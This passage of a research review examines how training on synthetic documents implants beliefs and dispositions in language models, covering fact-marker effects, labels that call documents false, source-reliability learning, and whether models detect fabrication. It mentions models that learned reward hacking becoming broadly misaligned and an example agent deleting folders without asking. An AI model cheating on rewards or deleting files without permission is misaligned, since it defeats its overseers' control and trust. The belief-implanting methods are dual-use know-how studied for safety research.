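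The standard recipe may add to the problem. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on the documents alone kept bringing up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. For example, a model asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare diseases might start describing the trial results of a particular ALS drug. The researchers reduced this by mixing in web pages and by starting each document with a fixed marker that the model did not have to predict. The marker teaches the model to raise the subject mainly when the marker is present. That is useful for a fact that should come up only when relevant, but a disposition has to show up even when nobody has mentioned it. A developer who uses this recipe for Tessel may be training the model to follow the rule mainly when the marker is present.

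Jose and Stastny used the same marker in documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Training on these documents did not stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming broadly misaligned, although the model had passed every kind of belief-depth test and judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. Putting a sentence with the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the misalignment. One version of that sentence became unreliable in the model trained on the documents, although its message matched theirs.

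Belief-depth tests are therefore a poor guide to how a model will generalise from later training. A prompt may work better here because it applies directly to the answers being rewarded, while the model has to recall a background belief each time, though this explanation is untested.

### Documents that say they are false

A developer might hope to make a document harmless by labelling it. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and had been added to the training data to implant a false belief. In a stronger version, they also summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were untrue. In another, they labelled the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

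The labels weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts and had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers showed the models a labelled document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily identified it as false. Either they didn't apply this while training on the document, or they absorbed the claim anyway.

The training objective may explain this. After the label, the model still has to predict several hundred words about cakes at 450°F, and it predicts them better if it stores the number. The label is only one sentence, and nothing in the objective trains the model to keep it attached to the number. But the model already has a great deal of knowledge that contradicts inverse cube gravity, so a hint that the text is fiction may be enough to keep it from adopting that claim.

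One kind of label did prevent the model from believing the false facts. The researchers trained a model on chats in which the system prompt gave the facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed any of them. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of an ordinary document fully prevented belief in the egregious facts but not in the rest.

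Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to play a role, and that training changes that role instead of the model's usual truthful character. This is close to Marks and colleagues' account of inoculation prompting. On this view, a label helps only if it changes who is speaking, which it can't do in a document because there is no Assistant whose role could change.

If the same is true of dispositions, labelling a story about a treacherous AI as fiction would offer little protection. That is a large extrapolation, because believing a claim about baking is very different from behaving treacherously.

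A denial inside a claim is different from a label on the document. "Tessel never deletes files without asking" is a true description of Tessel, and the developer wants the model to learn it, including the "never". A small experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether the model would learn the "never". The researchers trained a model on statements that a made-up name is, or is not, a certain famous person. When they asked directly whom the name referred to, the model had learned the "is" statements better, as it should. When they asked about something that followed from the identity, such as the country where the person lived, the "is" statements had no advantage.

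So a model may handle a "not" correctly when asked about the claim itself but lose it in anything further removed, and behaviour is at least one step removed from the claim. The documents denying that Claude cheats reduced cheating somewhat, so a negative description doesn't always backfire. Still, it seems safer to write "Tessel lists the files and waits for an answer" than to write only about what Tessel never does, because the positive version describes the behaviour the developer wants.

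### Learning which source to trust

Real training data contains conflicting claims about AI systems, some of them outdated or dishonest. In their second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3-175B could learn which of two sources to follow. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. They then tested the model on what the remaining 20 chatbots do.

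When TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time, compared with 100% when TechNews had been right about 90% of them and 92% when it had been right about 75%. When the outlets were equally reliable, the model chose TechNews 60% of the time, close to an even split. These are averages over five training runs.

The model only had to recall the description, not follow it. Berglund and colleagues also tried having the model act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive.

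Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the reliability of earlier text can change how much a model learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on statements linking aliases to people and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with the first string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first string linked an alias to Cleopatra, the alias was a queen in the answers.

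In a second stage, the model trained only on new statements, with no questions to show which were right. It still absorbed more from statements that began with the first string. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. If statements with each string had been right equally often in the first stage, the model treated the strings alike.

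The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. If training takes a small step of size η on a statement s, the loss (prediction error) on a related question q changes by about

change in loss on q ≈ −η · (gradient of s) · (gradient of q)

where the second dot is an inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If they do, learning the statement also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns to predict the statement and the answer stays as it was. The researchers found that, after the first stage, gradients were better aligned for statements with the reliable string. What caused the alignment is unclear.

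These results seem to contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found no difference in belief when they rewrote their documents to credit the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

The two findings are compatible because the source helped the model make predictions only in the earlier experiments, where the outlet or string predicted something else in the training data. The documents about cakes and gravity contained no disagreement between sources, so a famous name predicted nothing. The model might still have given famous sources more weight because of their prestige in the pretraining data, but apparently it didn't.

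The credibility test may also have missed a small effect because it used the full set of documents. Suppose that each document raises the log-odds of believing a claim by 0.002 if the source is trusted and 0.001 if it is doubtful, starting from −5, or a probability of 0.7%. These numbers are invented for illustration. After 2,000 documents, the model would believe the trusted source's claim with a probability of 27% and the doubtful one's with 5%. After 40,000, both probabilities would be practically 100%. A difference that the test missed could therefore still matter for a claim the model rarely sees.

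A later method relies on a model learning to trust a source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They also included some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. When tested on simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

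The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model gave in under pressure more often than models trained on documents about one fact. In preliminary tests, the method did not improve staged safety scenarios, partly because a model this small often already acts as if it believes an ordinary scenario prompt.

### Could a capable model see through the documents?

Critics of the method object that it works only if the model doesn't detect that the documents are made up. They argue that a capable model should infer this from the style and message that thousands of documents share, and learn to repeat their claims without treating them as true. If so, descriptions of an AI's character would become less effective as models improve.

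The available evidence mostly goes against the claim that models resist training on documents they recognise as synthetic, at least for the models tested. The original Llama rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also taught a model about the technique in advance, using 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained it. In another version, they put the post in the prompt of a model that already held the false belief. Neither the advance training nor the prompt made any difference.

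Across open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as much as smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which the researchers had to train on chats instead of documents, the largest model believed them most strongly. Longer reasoning didn't help models reject the facts. Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when the prompt told it to look for contradictions.

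These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and none had been trained to question its own beliefs. Slocum and colleagues note that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to do so, and that this could change. There is stronger evidence that models don't use signs of fabrication than that they couldn't.

There are signs that a belief has been implanted through synthetic documents. These documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and asking a trained model whether it holds any surprising beliefs often reveals the implanted one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them. However, researchers apply these tools from outside, often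 by comparing the model with its earlier version, which the model can't do when answering a question.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of private disbelief by translating a model's intermediate activity into words and counting how often terms such as "false" or "mistaken" appeared while the model discussed a claim. The translations contained many such terms when the original model discussed false claims. When a model trained on documents about one false fact was tested, they contained few for that fact but many for other false facts, so the model had not simply lost its general ability to detect falsehoods.

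Models trained on documents about a single fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, including both famous fictions such as Hogwarts and made-up names that no model had seen before. The researchers measured this ability by asking models whether various things were real or fictional, then subtracting the average probability of "real" for invented things from the average for real ones. A perfect score is 1. A model that has lost some of this ability might accept fabricated documents because it is worse at recognising invention, not because the documents are convincing.

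A model could treat a description of its own disposition as doubtful without detecting any fabrication. It can't check whether Dustin Johnson turned down a golf tour, but it can sometimes compare a description of itself with how it has just behaved. If Tessel was trained on documents saying that it always asks, but the conversation shows that it deleted three folders without asking, the prompt contains evidence against the description.
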